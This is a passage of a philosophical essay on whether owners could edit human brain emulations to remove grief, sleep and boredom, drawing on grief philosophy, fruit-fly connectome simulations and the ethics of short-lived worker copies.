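In *Finding the Good in Grief* (2017), the philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that grief is an opportunity for self-knowledge. He argues that people grieve for those who helped define what they value and who they want to be. When such a person dies, plans and habits that depended on them stop making sense, and the survivor has to work out what she still cares about. Her mixed emotions help her do this. If she is angry that her father missed her graduation, she learns how much she wanted him there. Cholbi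 compares the pain of grief to the pain he felt when running long distances, which he never enjoyed but would not have wanted to remove.

People can learn what they value in gentler ways, such as changing jobs, and Cholbi admits that some grief teaches nothing. But he claims that once someone has died, it is better for the survivor to grieve than to be indifferent. He doesn't claim that the lesson makes up for the death.

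Others think grief is only a side effect of attachment. The psychologist John Archer, whose work Nesse discusses, argues that evolution favoured bonds that last while people are apart but could not produce bonds that end when one of them dies. A bereaved person therefore keeps searching for someone who will not come back. If Archer is right, an engineer might be able to separate love from grief.

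Nesse suspects that grief has a use of its own. A mother whose child has drowned will keep her other children away from the water, and people who dread such a loss take more care to prevent it. He points out that people grieve for close relatives they seldom see, and that grief seems to increase with genetic relatedness, although some of that evidence comes from estimates of grief rather than actual bereavements. Because grief mostly benefits the griever's relatives, Nesse sees no personal disadvantage in taking a hypothetical drug that safely blocked the pain, but he worries that families would grow less close if everyone took it.

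### Four different edits

An owner could change the lawyer's grief in at least four ways, and these arguments apply to some more than others. Suppose her closest friend, another emulation, dies in a fire that destroys his hardware and every saved copy of him.

The mildest edit would shorten her grief, perhaps from two months to two weeks. Pearce could welcome this as a first step, and on Archer's account less of a useless pain is better than more. Nesse would ask whether two weeks of pain were still enough to make her protect her other friends. Moller would regret her quick recovery, but he regrets the same thing in most people alive today. Cholbi (2018) replies to him in *Regret, Resilience, and the Nature of Grief* that suffering is only one part of grief, which is a long process of attending to the relationship. The lawyer could continue that process after the pain had gone, unless the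 edit also ended her interest in her friend. On the "continuing bonds" model, which Millar and Lopez-Cantero (2022) discuss in *Grief, continuing bonds, and unreciprocated love*, the relationship often continues in a new form.

Some traditions recommend keeping grief brief. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) traces the view that people should minimise grief to Buddhist, Daoist and Stoic writing. Philosophy Break quotes the Daoist philosopher Zhuangzi as saying that his wife's death affected him at first but that he soon thought the matter through.

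A stronger edit would let the lawyer love her friend but never grieve for him. Moller imagines such people and calls them the Super-resilient. They would risk their lives for their spouses, yet when a spouse dies they shrug and turn on the television. Both of his regrets apply fully to them. On Cholbi's view, the lawyer would miss one of her best chances to understand herself, although she would still have to rearrange her life. Archer's account gives no reason to object as long as her love is unaffected, and Pearce could accept the edit if something else served whatever useful function grief serves.

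Whether her love would be unaffected is partly an empirical question. Moller stipulates that the Super-resilient care as much as anyone before a loss, but Nesse suspects that the prospect of pain is part of what makes people careful with each other. An owner could put edited and unedited copies of the lawyer through the same emergency and compare how hard each tried to save her friend.

Grieving without pain comes closest to what Pearce proposes. News of the fire would lower the lawyer's mood from 20 to, say, 8. She would think about her friend constantly and know that her life had become worse, but she would never feel bad. If the fall in mood were large and lasting, Moller's objection would be much weaker, because her feelings would still reflect the size of her loss. The fall would serve the purpose Nesse describes only if she dreaded it as much as people now dread pain. Archer's account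 favours the edit, though the lawyer might still waste time searching for her friend.

Cholbi, who resists the edit most, says in the 2017 article that entirely painless episodes hardly count as grief. But if self-knowledge comes from attention and a variety of emotions, the lawyer might gain it without the pain, whether or not the process counted as grief. His example of St Augustine is more persuasive. After a close friend died, Augustine hated the places they had shared and took delight only in tears. Someone who mourns like that may want it to hurt, which is a good reason to refuse the edit for herself, but not on behalf of others.

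The last edit would prevent grief by making the lawyer unable to form attachments. An employer might like it best, since it would also save the hours she spent with her friend, but it has the least support from these writers. Meursault, the narrator of Albert Camus's novel *The Stranger*, feels nothing at his mother's funeral, and Cholbi pities him for lacking the attachment that would make grief intelligible. Moller's regrets would not arise, but only because the lawyer would never have had the relationship whose value he wants survivors to feel. Archer and Nesse think attachment brings great benefits, so giving it up to avoid grief would lose more than it gained. Pearce hopes to strengthen empathy and trust, but if the lawyer were just as happy without friends, he would have to object on grounds other than her own suffering.

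### Whether the objection is about being human

Judged by her traits, the lawyer would clearly still be human if she grieved only briefly, since many people already do. Cameron is human too, and nobody would think otherwise if they learned that she had never grieved. Painless grief is less like any recorded human experience, but a mind that loves its friends and misses them when they die still has most of what is typical of human attachment and grief. Removing attachment would put the lawyer's humanity most in doubt, because families and friendships depend on attachment.

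Pearce's whole programme would change far more than grief. HedWeb's *The Hedonistic Imperative (2026)*, an unsigned successor to his 1995 work, predicts that the programme's eventual beneficiaries will not be "recognisably human in their hedonic architecture". It still supports the programme because it considers ending so much suffering worth that change.

Moller's example suggests that humanity is not the main issue. He introduces the Super-resilient as "alien persons (or modified humans)", and his argument applies equally to both. If aliens who never grieve are missing something important, it cannot be their humanity. An edit could also remove something very human but of very little value, if it removed only the months of useless rumination that can follow a death, which Nesse regards as a rough edge left by evolution.

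The better objection is that the lawyer might understand less about her own life, or that her friend might matter less to her than he believed. She could reasonably accept some of these losses to avoid months of misery, but it is harder to defend an employer who accepts them for her. Even the 2026 HedWeb manifesto warns against "mandatory positivity for workforces". If a firm ended most of its workers every evening and the owner edited the rest so that they missed nobody, the owner would also be removing one of the few reasons anyone there had to object.

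## How far an emulation could be edited without understanding it

An owner who wants to take away the contract lawyer's grief first has to know what to change in her brain. Hanson expects owners to know too little to make more than tweaks, and his case that emulations stay recognisably human depends heavily on this. Alexander and Shulman think owners could achieve a lot by testing changes on copies. Nobody has a human emulation to test, but researchers have switched cells on and off in a model of a fly's brain and checked the results in living flies. This gives some idea of what an editor could do without understanding how the brain works.

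### Copying drugs and injuries

The easiest edits would copy drugs, injuries and electrical stimulation, whose effects on living brains medicine already roughly knows. Doctors often know that a drug lifts mood or keeps people awake without knowing quite why. An owner would copy the drug's effect by finding the receptors it acts on and changing how the emulated cells respond there. The owner would copy an injury by stopping certain cells from firing, and electrical stimulation by making them fire.

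Simulating a drug works only if the emulation contains whatever the drug acts on. Zanichelli and colleagues report that current brain models mostly leave out neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine change how whole groups of cells respond, and that nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. An emulation with a simplified version of dopamine might talk and work normally but react to a simulated stimulant differently from a person. More detail would let an owner use more existing medical knowledge, but would also make the emulation more expensive to run.

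Medicine also offers a limited list of effects. It has drugs for staying awake, but none that makes people love contract law.

### Ten thousand random changes

To go beyond that list, an owner could make changes at random and keep the ones that help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the owner tries 10,000 random changes on copies of the lawyer and that one in 1,000 raises her output by 2 per cent. That gives ten useful changes. If they don't interfere with one another, together they raise her output by about 22 per cent (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22).

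The ten changes may well interfere with each other. If they all work by making her less distractible, the first might do nearly everything the others could, and the total gain would be close to 2 per cent. If each change adds half as much as the one before it, the total is about 4 per cent. The owner could find the best combination without knowing why some changes clash, because there are only 1,023 to test. Testing them all would take about a tenth as many trials as the original search.

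The search could also be quick. A copy running at a thousand times human speed would experience a month in about 44 minutes. With enough hardware, the owner could test all 10,000 changes at once.

A 2 per cent gain is harder to tell from luck. Suppose the lawyer's output varies by about 10 per cent from day to day. Her average over 30 days would have a standard error of 1.8 per cent, nearly as large as the gain, so hundreds of useless changes could look as good as the useful ones. Running thirty copies of each change would reduce the error enough, to a third of 1 per cent, but the owner would need 300,000 copies. At $2 for each hour that a copy experiences, the month would cost about $438 million.

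A large lineage could afford that. A gain of 22 per cent is worth 44 cents for each hour a copy works, so a million copies would repay the cost after about 1,000 hours of work each, or about one calendar hour at a thousand times human speed. At that speed, even a 4 per cent gain would repay it within six calendar hours, unless rivals caught up first and lowered the price of a contract.

The weakest assumption is that one in 1,000 random changes would help, because nobody knows the true rate. If it were one in a million, finding ten useful changes would cost about $438 billion. Hanson and Alexander could agree about everything else and still reach different conclusions by guessing this rate differently.

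### Harms the tests would miss

Counting the contracts each copy checks in a month would measure its output, but would miss harms that take longer to appear, such as a slow slide into depression. A longer test could catch many of these. At a thousand times human speed, two years of experience would take less than 18 hours, though it would cost 24 times as much as a month. Rare harms are harder to catch. If a change makes one copy in 1,000 panic in an emergency, a test on 30 copies has a 97 per cent chance of missing it.

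Other harms would never show up in the count, however long the test ran. The lawyer might lose interest in her friends, or become willing to ignore a bad clause when a client asks her to. The search could even favour such changes, since an edit that weakened her friendships would leave her more time for contracts and might well be among the ten winners. The owner could make her less human without intending to, by keeping whatever raised output.

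If Shulman is right that random alterations usually do harm, most of the 300,000 copies in the search would spend their month impaired or ill before the owner deleted them. This harm would be much larger than any the ten useful changes might do to one worker, and every new search would repeat it.

### Resizing regions and exchanging parts

Enlarging a brain region is one of Hanson's examples of a tweak, but the editor needs to know where the region ends and how the new cells should connect. The editor could duplicate every cell in the region with all its connections, then halve the strength of each cell's output so that the rest of the brain receives the same total signal. At first the larger region would do what the smaller one did. It would become more useful only if the duplicates learned different things, so the emulation would have to reproduce learning accurately. Shrinking a region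 is easier because the editor only has to delete or silence cells, which mimics an injury.

Exchanging parts between minds requires the most understanding. Bostrom's market in rented modules depends on it. To give the lawyer a colleague's language region, an editor has to know which cells in one brain correspond to which in the other, and what the signals crossing the boundary mean. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) mention a demanding standard for understanding part of a system, which is being able to describe its inputs, outputs and workings so accurately that an artificial part could replace it. Making a module that worked in anyone's brain would require something close to that level of understanding.

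Exchange should be easier in flies. Mineault explains that fly brains are wired in much the same way across individuals and that this wiring drives much of what they do, whereas the mammalian cortex relies more on learning. Researchers can therefore compare individual flies in great detail. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) announced the first comparison of male and female fly brains down to the synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to each other. Two lawyers have learned different things in different orders, so their cortices would probably be much harder to match.

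Training might make up for the missing knowledge. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a network based on the wiring of a worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly's body. They trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into movements of the fly's legs, and the fly walked. An owner might train a similar adapter between one person's language region and another person's brain.

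But the adapter might then be producing most of the behavior. Brunton and colleagues suggest that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's wiring, because all the learning took place in the adapter. In their published reviews, reviewers of *The digital sphinx* point out that Brunton's team never ran that comparison. One reviewer adds that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm's wiring may have supplied a rhythm useful for walking. Similarly, if the lawyer spoke fluently after a transplant, her owner would not know whether the colleague's language region was responsible.

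### Switching cells on and off in a fly model

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) models 127,400 neurons from a map of an adult fruit fly's brain. Every neuron follows the same rule. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts, and signals from other neurons push it up or down before it drifts back. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. The strength of a signal from one neuron to another is the number of synapses between them multiplied by 0.275 millivolts, positive if the first neuron excites others and negative if it inhibits them. The researchers took the other values from earlier measurements and models, and left only the 0.275 millivolts free to adjust.

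They then activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 signals a second and watched a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube. The motor neuron fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only one of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

Next, the researchers tried something very like the edits an emulation's owner might make. They activated 106 types of cell in the model, one type at a time, and did the same in living flies bred so that light would switch on the chosen cells. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted no effect for the other 95, and was wrong about 4. That is 101 correct predictions out of 106, but guessing "no effect" every time would have got 92 right. The more telling result is that the model identified 10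 of the 14 types that did make the fly extend its proboscis.

The model was less accurate at predicting which cells a fly needs. Earlier experiments had found five cell types that a fly needs to start feeding on sugar, and silencing them in the model gave the expected result for three. For water, the model predicted that six types were necessary, and five of them were. Across all 164 testable predictions, 91 per cent were right, or 84 per cent excluding the 106 activation tests.

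The model predicted that activating a group of taste cells called Ir94e would suppress feeding, and it did so in living flies, although researchers had thought these cells attracted flies to food. This counts against relying on opacity to keep emulations human, because an editor can sometimes discover what a change will do by running the model, without first working out what the cells are for.

Shiu and colleagues trace some of the model's failures to inhibition, since every neuron in the model starts out silent and an inhibitory cell has nothing to suppress unless something else is active. Another failure involves a cell type that flies need for feeding, which seems to use neuropeptides, signalling chemicals that the model leaves out. An owner who wanted to change the lawyer's boredom or grief would probably have to deal with such chemicals, so the model is weakest where many of the proposed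 edits would act.

Silencing a single neuron mattered most when the sugar signal was weak, because other routes through the brain made up for the loss when the signal was strong. Similarly, an owner who tested an edited emulation of a lawyer only on easy contracts, after a good rest, might miss damage that shows up when the work is hard or the emulation is tired.

The model also bears on Hanson's claim that a brain is too integrated for anyone to remove one part cleanly. At matched levels of stimulation, sugar activated 377 neurons and water activated 391, with 250 in common. When the researchers silenced sugar-sensing cells in living flies, the flies also responded less to water. But sugar and bitter tastes shared only two active neurons. An editor could probably remove a fly's response to bitterness without much affecting its taste for sugar, but could not edit its responses to sugar and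 water separately in the same way. Some human traits may also be separable, but an editor would have to test to find out which.

### Why the simulated flies are not uploads

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Philip Shiu leads engineering, released a video of this model controlling a simulated body. The fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. Eon's chief executive then announced online that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*.

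The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes more modest claims. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. The simulation uses a handful of them as controls. Two steer and another sets the forward speed, while separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, work out how to move the legs. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. Signals from the eyes reach the brain model but have little influence on what the fly does, and hunger, learning and hormones are largely missing. Eon Systems says the result does not prove that a brain's structure is enough to reproduce all of a fly's behaviour.

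The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Shiu as saying that the simulation is "not a full blown copy of a fly". In the same article, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says any random network might make that body walk if someone connected it the same way. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, who had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Hanson, who also advises Eon, reposted the comment.

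The male fly map of September 2026 is more complete. The finished map has about 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so a simulation can pass signals from the brain to the neurons that control the muscles. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier version that covered the whole central nervous system.

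Amateurs soon put the map to other uses. Ferreira (2026), in *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet*, lists simulated flies that play the video game Doom, parallel park and trade bitcoin. Kharas (2026), in *We Hijacked a Fruit Fly’s Brain and Made It Write VICE Headlines*, reports that some coders became famous for taking the fly brain and "turning it bisexual". One of the more careful projects, *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), simulates all 166,700 neurons with the settings from Shiu's model. A webcam supplies vision, the motor neurons drive a small walking machine, and the machine's sensors send signals about its movements back to the simulated brain. On a home graphics card, the simulation runs about one and a half times as fast as a real fly's nervous system, so a hobbyist could already test thousands of changes to the simulated brain.

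Mineault gives two main reasons why none of these projects is an upload. First, the map records how many connections run between two neurons, but not how strong or fast each connection is, or how each neuron responds to its inputs. A programmer has to guess these things or fit them to data. Second, most of the projects whose code he could find don't run a full loop from sensing to acting through the fly's own wiring. The fly that plays Beat Saber, a game about hitting blocks in time to music, trained on one song and can't play others. Other projects add a flexible learning program on top of the fly's wiring, or retrain the wiring itself for the task, and in those cases he thinks the map is "beside the point".

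He says only that the fly was "allegedly" bisexual. Models of this type leave out hormones and recent mating, which partly determine how a real fly responds to another fly. Without them, a coder can choose some pattern of output, call it courtship and change what triggers it. We learn very little from that about whether anyone could edit an animal's desires.

The wiring of a fly's brain clearly matters in Shiu's feeding experiment, but people can't tell from a video of a fly walking or trading whether it matters there too. Comparing the real wiring with scrambled versions is a better way to find out. Popular AI describes an October 2026 study in which the real wiring did better on two artificial tasks than versions in which each neuron kept its number of connections but not the neurons it connected to. Another study found no consistent advantage for the real wiring on a different task.

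### Removing transistors from a chip

Even when an edit has a clear and repeatable effect, the editor may not know what the edited part does. Jonas and Kording demonstrated this on a chip that engineers fully understand, the processor from an early Atari games console. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviour. Then they removed one transistor at a time, as a neuroscientist might damage one part of a brain, and checked whether each game would still start.

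Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of another 1,565 made no difference. Some of the others were needed by only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and one game happened to need an operation that the others could start without. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that the chip had a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording would not expect the pattern to hold for other games.

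The 1,565 transistors that seemed to do nothing should worry an emulation's owner more. None of them was needed to start three particular games, but another program might need them. If the lawyer can still check contracts after the owner deletes part of her brain, the deleted part may be one she needs only when a friend dies or someone asks her to do something wrong.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is not much like a games console's chip. The chip has one kind of transistor, while a human brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron and can sometimes reorganise itself after damage. This flexibility could make emulations more tolerant of careless edits but would make the effects harder to interpret, because an undamaged region might take over the work of a damaged one. The chip is simpler than a brain in nearly every respect, and the researchers could measure everything in it, yet their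 methods didn't reveal how it worked.

The study supports part of Hanson's position. The simulated chip ran its games whether or not anyone could explain it, as he expects of emulations, and thousands of experiments on it did not explain how it worked. But an owner who only wanted to stop Donkey Kong from running would have quickly found a way to do so without that explanation.

### Shallow and deep edits

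Hanson's tweaks are shallow edits, which only turn something up or down. A deep edit removes or rebuilds a capacity and leaves the rest working. The fly research suggests that shallow edits are practical without much understanding, as long as the emulation is accurate and the effect is easy to measure. Making the lawyer slower to get bored is probably a shallow edit. Nothing in the fly research is similar to a deep edit, such as removing her ability to form attachments while keeping her good at teamwork. The overlap between the cells that handle sugar and water suggests that some deep edits would fail because the same cells support both the capacity being removed and one being kept.

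Shallow edits could still add up to a deep one. Evolution built the human brain by keeping small changes that worked, without any understanding of brains. At 44 minutes a round, an owner could run 1,000 rounds of testing in about a month, each starting from the winners of the last. This would cost around $440 billion at the prices used above, and later rounds would probably find smaller gains. But Hanson's early period lasts a year or two, which is long enough for a rich lineage to try. Evolution also tested each brain on a whole life, including childhood, friendship and danger, so an employer who tested only contract work could breed a mind that was good at very little else. A lack of understanding therefore seems more likely to delay deep edits than to prevent them, and the length of the delay depends mostly on how often random changes help.

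An experiment on an emulated animal could settle much of this question, but biologists would first have to accept the emulation as accurate. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* calls for agreed criteria for success, and Zanichelli and colleagues want tests of how a model responds when disturbed, because matching recorded activity isn't enough. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* suggests looking for internal signals that biologists already know, such as the ring of activity that tracks which way a fly is facing.

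With such a fly, researchers could search blindly for changes that made it feed faster, without looking at how the changes worked. They would then test the fastest-feeding versions on everything the search had ignored, including courtship, memory and escape, and make the same changes in living flies where they could. If feeding kept improving while the other abilities disappeared one by one, Hanson's limit on tweaks would offer emulations little protection. If the gains soon stopped because every further change damaged feeding too, he would have good evidence that brains are too integrated to strip down blindly. Researchers would then have to repeat the experiment on a mammal, because learning shapes much more of a mammal's cortex than of a fly's brain.

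## Working without sleep or boredom, in short-lived copies and at high speed

Of the five edits, removing the need for sleep seems to threaten the contract lawyer's character least. Even Kass, who distrusts most enhancement, objects little to drugs that keep people awake. But it may be one of the hardest to make, because a faithful copy of her brain would do part of its learning during sleep.

### What a sleeping brain does

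When the lawyer learns something new, her hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records it quickly. During deep sleep the hippocampus replays some of the day's activity, and many neuroscientists think this helps the cortex build lasting memories. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton found early evidence of this replay in 1994. Cells that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept.

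Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli propose a second function for sleep. Learning mostly strengthens the connections between neurons, and if nothing weakened them, the brain would use more and more energy and have less and less room to learn. They think sleep weakens connections overall, which leaves the brain ready to learn again the next day. Others dispute how general this is, since some connections seem to grow stronger during sleep.

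An emulation has no tissue to repair, so it could probably do without some of what sleep does for a body. What sleep does for memory would be harder to remove. If the model copies the way connections strengthen with use, it also needs whatever weakens them again. If an owner deleted sleep, an emulated lawyer might work well for a few days before she began to forget last week's contracts and struggle with this week's. Programmers could perhaps run the necessary processes in the background while she stayed awake, but they would first have to know what those processes were.

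A much easier edit would stop her feeling sleepy, but the evidence suggests that her work would still suffer without sleep. In discussing how fatigue lowers output, Shulman cites a 2003 experiment by Van Dongen and colleagues. They studied 48 healthy adults, some of whom had four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks, while others went three nights without sleep. Mental performance got steadily worse in the four-hour and six-hour groups, eventually matching that of people who had missed up to two whole nights, but their sleepiness increased only slightly after the first few days.

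Lapses of attention rose almost in line with the total time people had spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours in a row. Someone who is awake 18 hours a day exceeds that threshold by about 2.2 hours each day, or about 30 hours over two weeks. If an emulated brain worked the same way, a lawyer who never slept would accumulate those 30 excess hours before the end of her second day, without feeling sleepy as a warning.

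### People who need less sleep

An owner could get part of the edit's benefit by selecting people who naturally need little sleep. UCSF's *New Gene Helps Explain Why Some People Need Less Sleep* (2019) describes a man who slept about five and a half hours a night and his son, who slept a little over four. Both were healthy and energetic, and the geneticists Ying-Hui Fu and Louis Ptáček found a mutation in their NPSR1 gene. The same team had linked short sleep to the DEC2 gene in 2009. People with the DEC2 mutation averaged 6.25 hours a night, compared with 8.06 for people without it, according to UCSF's *After 10 Year Search Scientists Find Second Short Sleep Gene* (2019).

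*The SIK3-N783Y mutation is associated with the human natural short sleep trait* (Chen, Xing and colleagues, 2025) adds another gene to those linked to short sleep. The carrier was a healthy woman in her 70s who slept 6.3 hours a night. ScienceAlert counts hers as the fifth such mutation.

Someone who sleeps 6.25 hours a night instead of 8.06 has a waking day about 11 per cent longer. In the market for contract lawyers, a lineage with that advantage could drive out other lineages without anyone editing a brain.

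The mutations may matter less than these families suggest. *The impact of Mendelian sleep and circadian genetic variants* (Weedon, Jones and colleagues, 2022) looked for them in more than 190,000 people who were not selected for how they slept. The 69 British carriers of a variant in ADRB1, another reported short-sleep gene, said they slept 7.1 hours on average, compared with 7.2 for people without it. Ten carriers of the DEC2 variant reported an average of 7.3 hours. Nobody in the British sample carried the NPSR1 mutation, and the study was too early to test SIK3. Researchers usually discover such variants in families known for short sleep, where other genes or habits may also contribute.

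An owner who copied a whole short sleeper would copy those other causes too, whereas one who imitated a single mutation might gain nothing. Evidence from mice does suggest that one gene can be enough. Scientific American reports that mice with the DEC2 mutation needed less sleep than their littermates, and that the gene helps control orexin, a brain hormone that promotes wakefulness. An editor could try raising orexin in an emulation if the model included it. The owner should also test volunteers before scanning them, because Scientific American's *Why Do Some People Need Less Sleep?* reports that many people who think they are short sleepers sleep seven to nine hours in a laboratory.

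Sleeping less does not always worsen memory. *Enhanced memory despite severe sleep loss in Drosophila insomniac mutants* describes flies that lack a gene called *inc*, sleep very little and remember unusually well. But these flies still sleep, and so do all the human short sleepers. They show that some brains get by on less sleep, but they give an editor little reason to think that a brain could manage with none.

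### What boredom is for

The psychologists Shane Bench and Heather Lench argue that boredom pushes people to change goals when the present one no longer holds their attention. In experiments they published in 2019, bored people looked for a different experience even when it was likely to be unpleasant. In a 2014 study, Timothy Wilson and colleagues left volunteers alone for 15 minutes with their thoughts and a button that gave an electric shock they had earlier said they would pay to avoid. Twelve of the 18 men and six of the 24 women pressed it. Curiosity may explain some of that, but few would probably have pressed it if they had been watching a good film.

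An employer might want workers to occasionally try something new. Suppose the lawyer checks one contract an hour and thinks of a new method. She will lose half a contract's work by trying it, and it has a one in 20 chance of making her 10 per cent faster. The expected gain is 0.005 contracts for every later hour, enough to make up for the lost work after 100 hours. A worker who never grows restless may never try new methods. But the owner needs only a few copies to experiment for a million others, and could keep boredom in those few and remove it from the rest.

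Boredom might also matter for its own sake. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, imagines a mind with almost all human values but no boredom. It finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. He argues that intelligence alone wouldn't prevent this, because an efficient mind explores only until further searching stops being worthwhile, then keeps using the best option it has found. Humans want some novelty even after that point.

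The mind he imagines has complete control over its future, unlike the lawyer. Without boredom she would still have friends to see and a sister to call, and plenty of people are content with the same job and holiday for decades. His argument is a better reason not to remove boredom from a whole civilisation than to worry about one patient worker. She faces the more ordinary danger of staying for a century in a job she would otherwise have left after a year.

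The philosopher Bernard Williams thought boredom would make an endless life unbearable. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973) he discusses a woman in a Karel Čapek play who has taken an elixir and been 42 for 300 years. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened. She has become cold and indifferent, and she refuses another dose. Williams argues that people go on living because of projects they want to complete, and that anyone who kept the same character forever would run out of them. If their character changed enough to give them new projects, it would be unclear why the original person should care about that future.

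An engineer might propose to cure her by removing her boredom. Williams anticipates this and suggests that her boredom is almost a way of perceiving how little her surroundings still offer her. Removing it would leave her situation just as poor and stop her from noticing. The philosopher John Martin Fischer replies that many pleasures, such as music and good food, can be enjoyed again and again if they are spaced out. If he is right, people with long lives need variety more than they need their boredom edited out. *against against boredom*, a LessWrong post, similarly recommends filling the world with interesting things and leaving people's capacity for boredom alone.

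An employer with a million tedious contracts to check can limit boredom by running enough copies of an emulation that each checks only one or two.

### A rested copy for every job

Alexander gives the example of an emulated surgeon whose operations are unrelated to one another. The employer takes a snapshot of the surgeon after a full night's sleep. A copy started from that snapshot operates until it tires, completes the operation in progress, and ends. A fresh copy from the same snapshot then takes the next patient. The employer can repeat this for years without the surgeon sleeping again, and each copy starts work feeling that it is on the first operation of the day. Several good nights of sleep before the snapshot would be sensible, because *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction* cites an experiment in which one recovery sleep did not undo the effects of a week of five-hour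 nights.

Hanson expects emulations to work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience. At $2 an hour for hardware, the contract lawyer costs $48 a day, so each hour of her work costs $4, or $6 if she works only eight hours. A task copy works for its whole life, so each hour of its work costs $2 plus a share of the cost of preparing the snapshot. If the lawyer rests for a day and the owner then starts 1,000 one-hour copies of her, the day of rest adds less than five cents to the cost of each. An hour of a task copy's work therefore costs about half as much as an hour from a lawyer who works 12 hours a day, and about a third as much as one from a lawyer who works eight, which agrees with Hanson's estimate.

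Removing sleep would save less. If the edited lawyer worked through the eight hours she used to sleep and kept her four hours of leisure, she would work 20 hours a day at $2.40 an hour. Even after rebuilding her brain, the owner would still pay more per hour than for an unedited task copy.

Fatigue is another reason to use short-lived copies. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Hanson says mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute, while rest restores about 1 per cent a minute. After an hour's work the lawyer is 6 per cent slower and needs six minutes to recover. Over the whole 66 minutes, she does about 88 per cent of the work she could have done without tiring. A copy that works for an hour and ends without resting averages 97 per cent, a further gain of 10 per cent.

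If fatigue were the only concern, the best copy would last a few seconds, but each copy has to read its instructions before it can work, so jobs need to be longer. If reading takes *s* minutes and fatigue removes a fraction *r* of performance each minute, output per minute is highest when the copy lasts about √(2*s*/*r*) minutes. With Hanson's figure of 0.001 for *r*, that is about 63 minutes for two minutes of reading and about 141 for ten. Hanson expects many task copies to last around an hour, which fits work with short instructions. Real fatigue is surely less regular, so the formula is only a rough guide.

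The owner gives up the copy's learning. Suppose each of 1,000 copies discovers a different way a clause can go wrong. The owner can keep one copy as the next template, but nobody knows how to merge it with the other 999. The copies could leave notes, and if each note took a minute to read, the template would need about 17 hours to read them all, which costs $34 and has to happen only once. But notes are a poor way to pass on skills that come from practice, such as sensing when a client is hiding something.

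Shulman suggests taking a new snapshot after a worker has learned what a job requires, then dividing the rest of the job among copies made from that snapshot. This works when the remaining tasks can proceed separately. It helps less with managing a team or with a six-month negotiation, where each day's talks depend on the day before. In such jobs, one worker has to experience events in order, remember them, and presumably sleep.

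Those are the jobs in which an employer would still pay for a worker who never slept, but they also rely most on memory, so a careless edit would do the most harm there. The edit might be safe in jobs that need no memory from one day to the next, but task copies have already made it unnecessary there.

Losing what a copy learns has one advantage for the employer. Hanson thinks brains become less flexible with experience, so an emulation that ran continuously would stop being competitive within a few subjective centuries. A snapshot doesn't age. Restarting the lawyer from one leaves her capacity for boredom intact but prevents it from ever having any effect. The lineage could check contracts for ten thousand subjective years without any copy becoming as bored as Williams's heroine, or working long enough to decide that the lineage should try something else.

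### Whether an hour is a human life

The task copy's brain hasn't been altered, so if the lawyer was human when the owner took the snapshot at nine o'clock, a copy that starts then is human by any test of traits. Ending at ten doesn't make it less human, since people who die young are human too. It is harder to say whether an hour spent checking a contract counts as a life or as a small part of a longer one.

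Hanson expects emulations to take the second view and treat the hour as forgotten. Transient global amnesia is a fairly close parallel. A person with this condition suddenly stops forming new memories, usually for a few hours. Patients know who they are and can hold a conversation, although they ask the same questions repeatedly. They recover but never remember those hours, and their families don't believe that somebody died when the attack ended.

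The parallel is imperfect because the patient who was confused at noon is still there at dinner, while the lawyer's copy is gone. The original was elsewhere having different experiences while the copy worked, and when the copy ends, none of its thoughts continue. Someone who accepts Parfit's view of survival can say that the loss is as small as the patient's, but someone who thinks each stream of experience matters separately will see a death. The medical case gives neither of them a reason to change their mind.

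Lasting amnesia shows that a person needs very little continuing memory to be human. Henry Molaison lost parts of both hippocampi in an operation for epilepsy in 1953. For the remaining 55 years of his life he forgot new events almost as soon as his attention moved on, yet he liked crosswords and was known for his good manners. He could still learn some skills, and got better at tracing a star in a mirror although he didn't remember practising. A brain infection in 1985 left Clive Wearing, a British musician, with a memory that lasted seconds. He filled diaries with entries saying he had just woken up for the first time, and greeted his wife joyfully whenever she came into the room.

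In some ways a task copy is much better off than Molaison and Wearing were. It remembers its childhood, its friends and the whole of its hour. But Molaison had carers who got to know him over decades, and Wearing's wife kept coming back. Other people carried on the relationships that the two men could not remember. When its hour ends, the copy loses both its memory of its friends and any chance of seeing them. It can also make plans, but it knows as it makes them that it won't carry them out.

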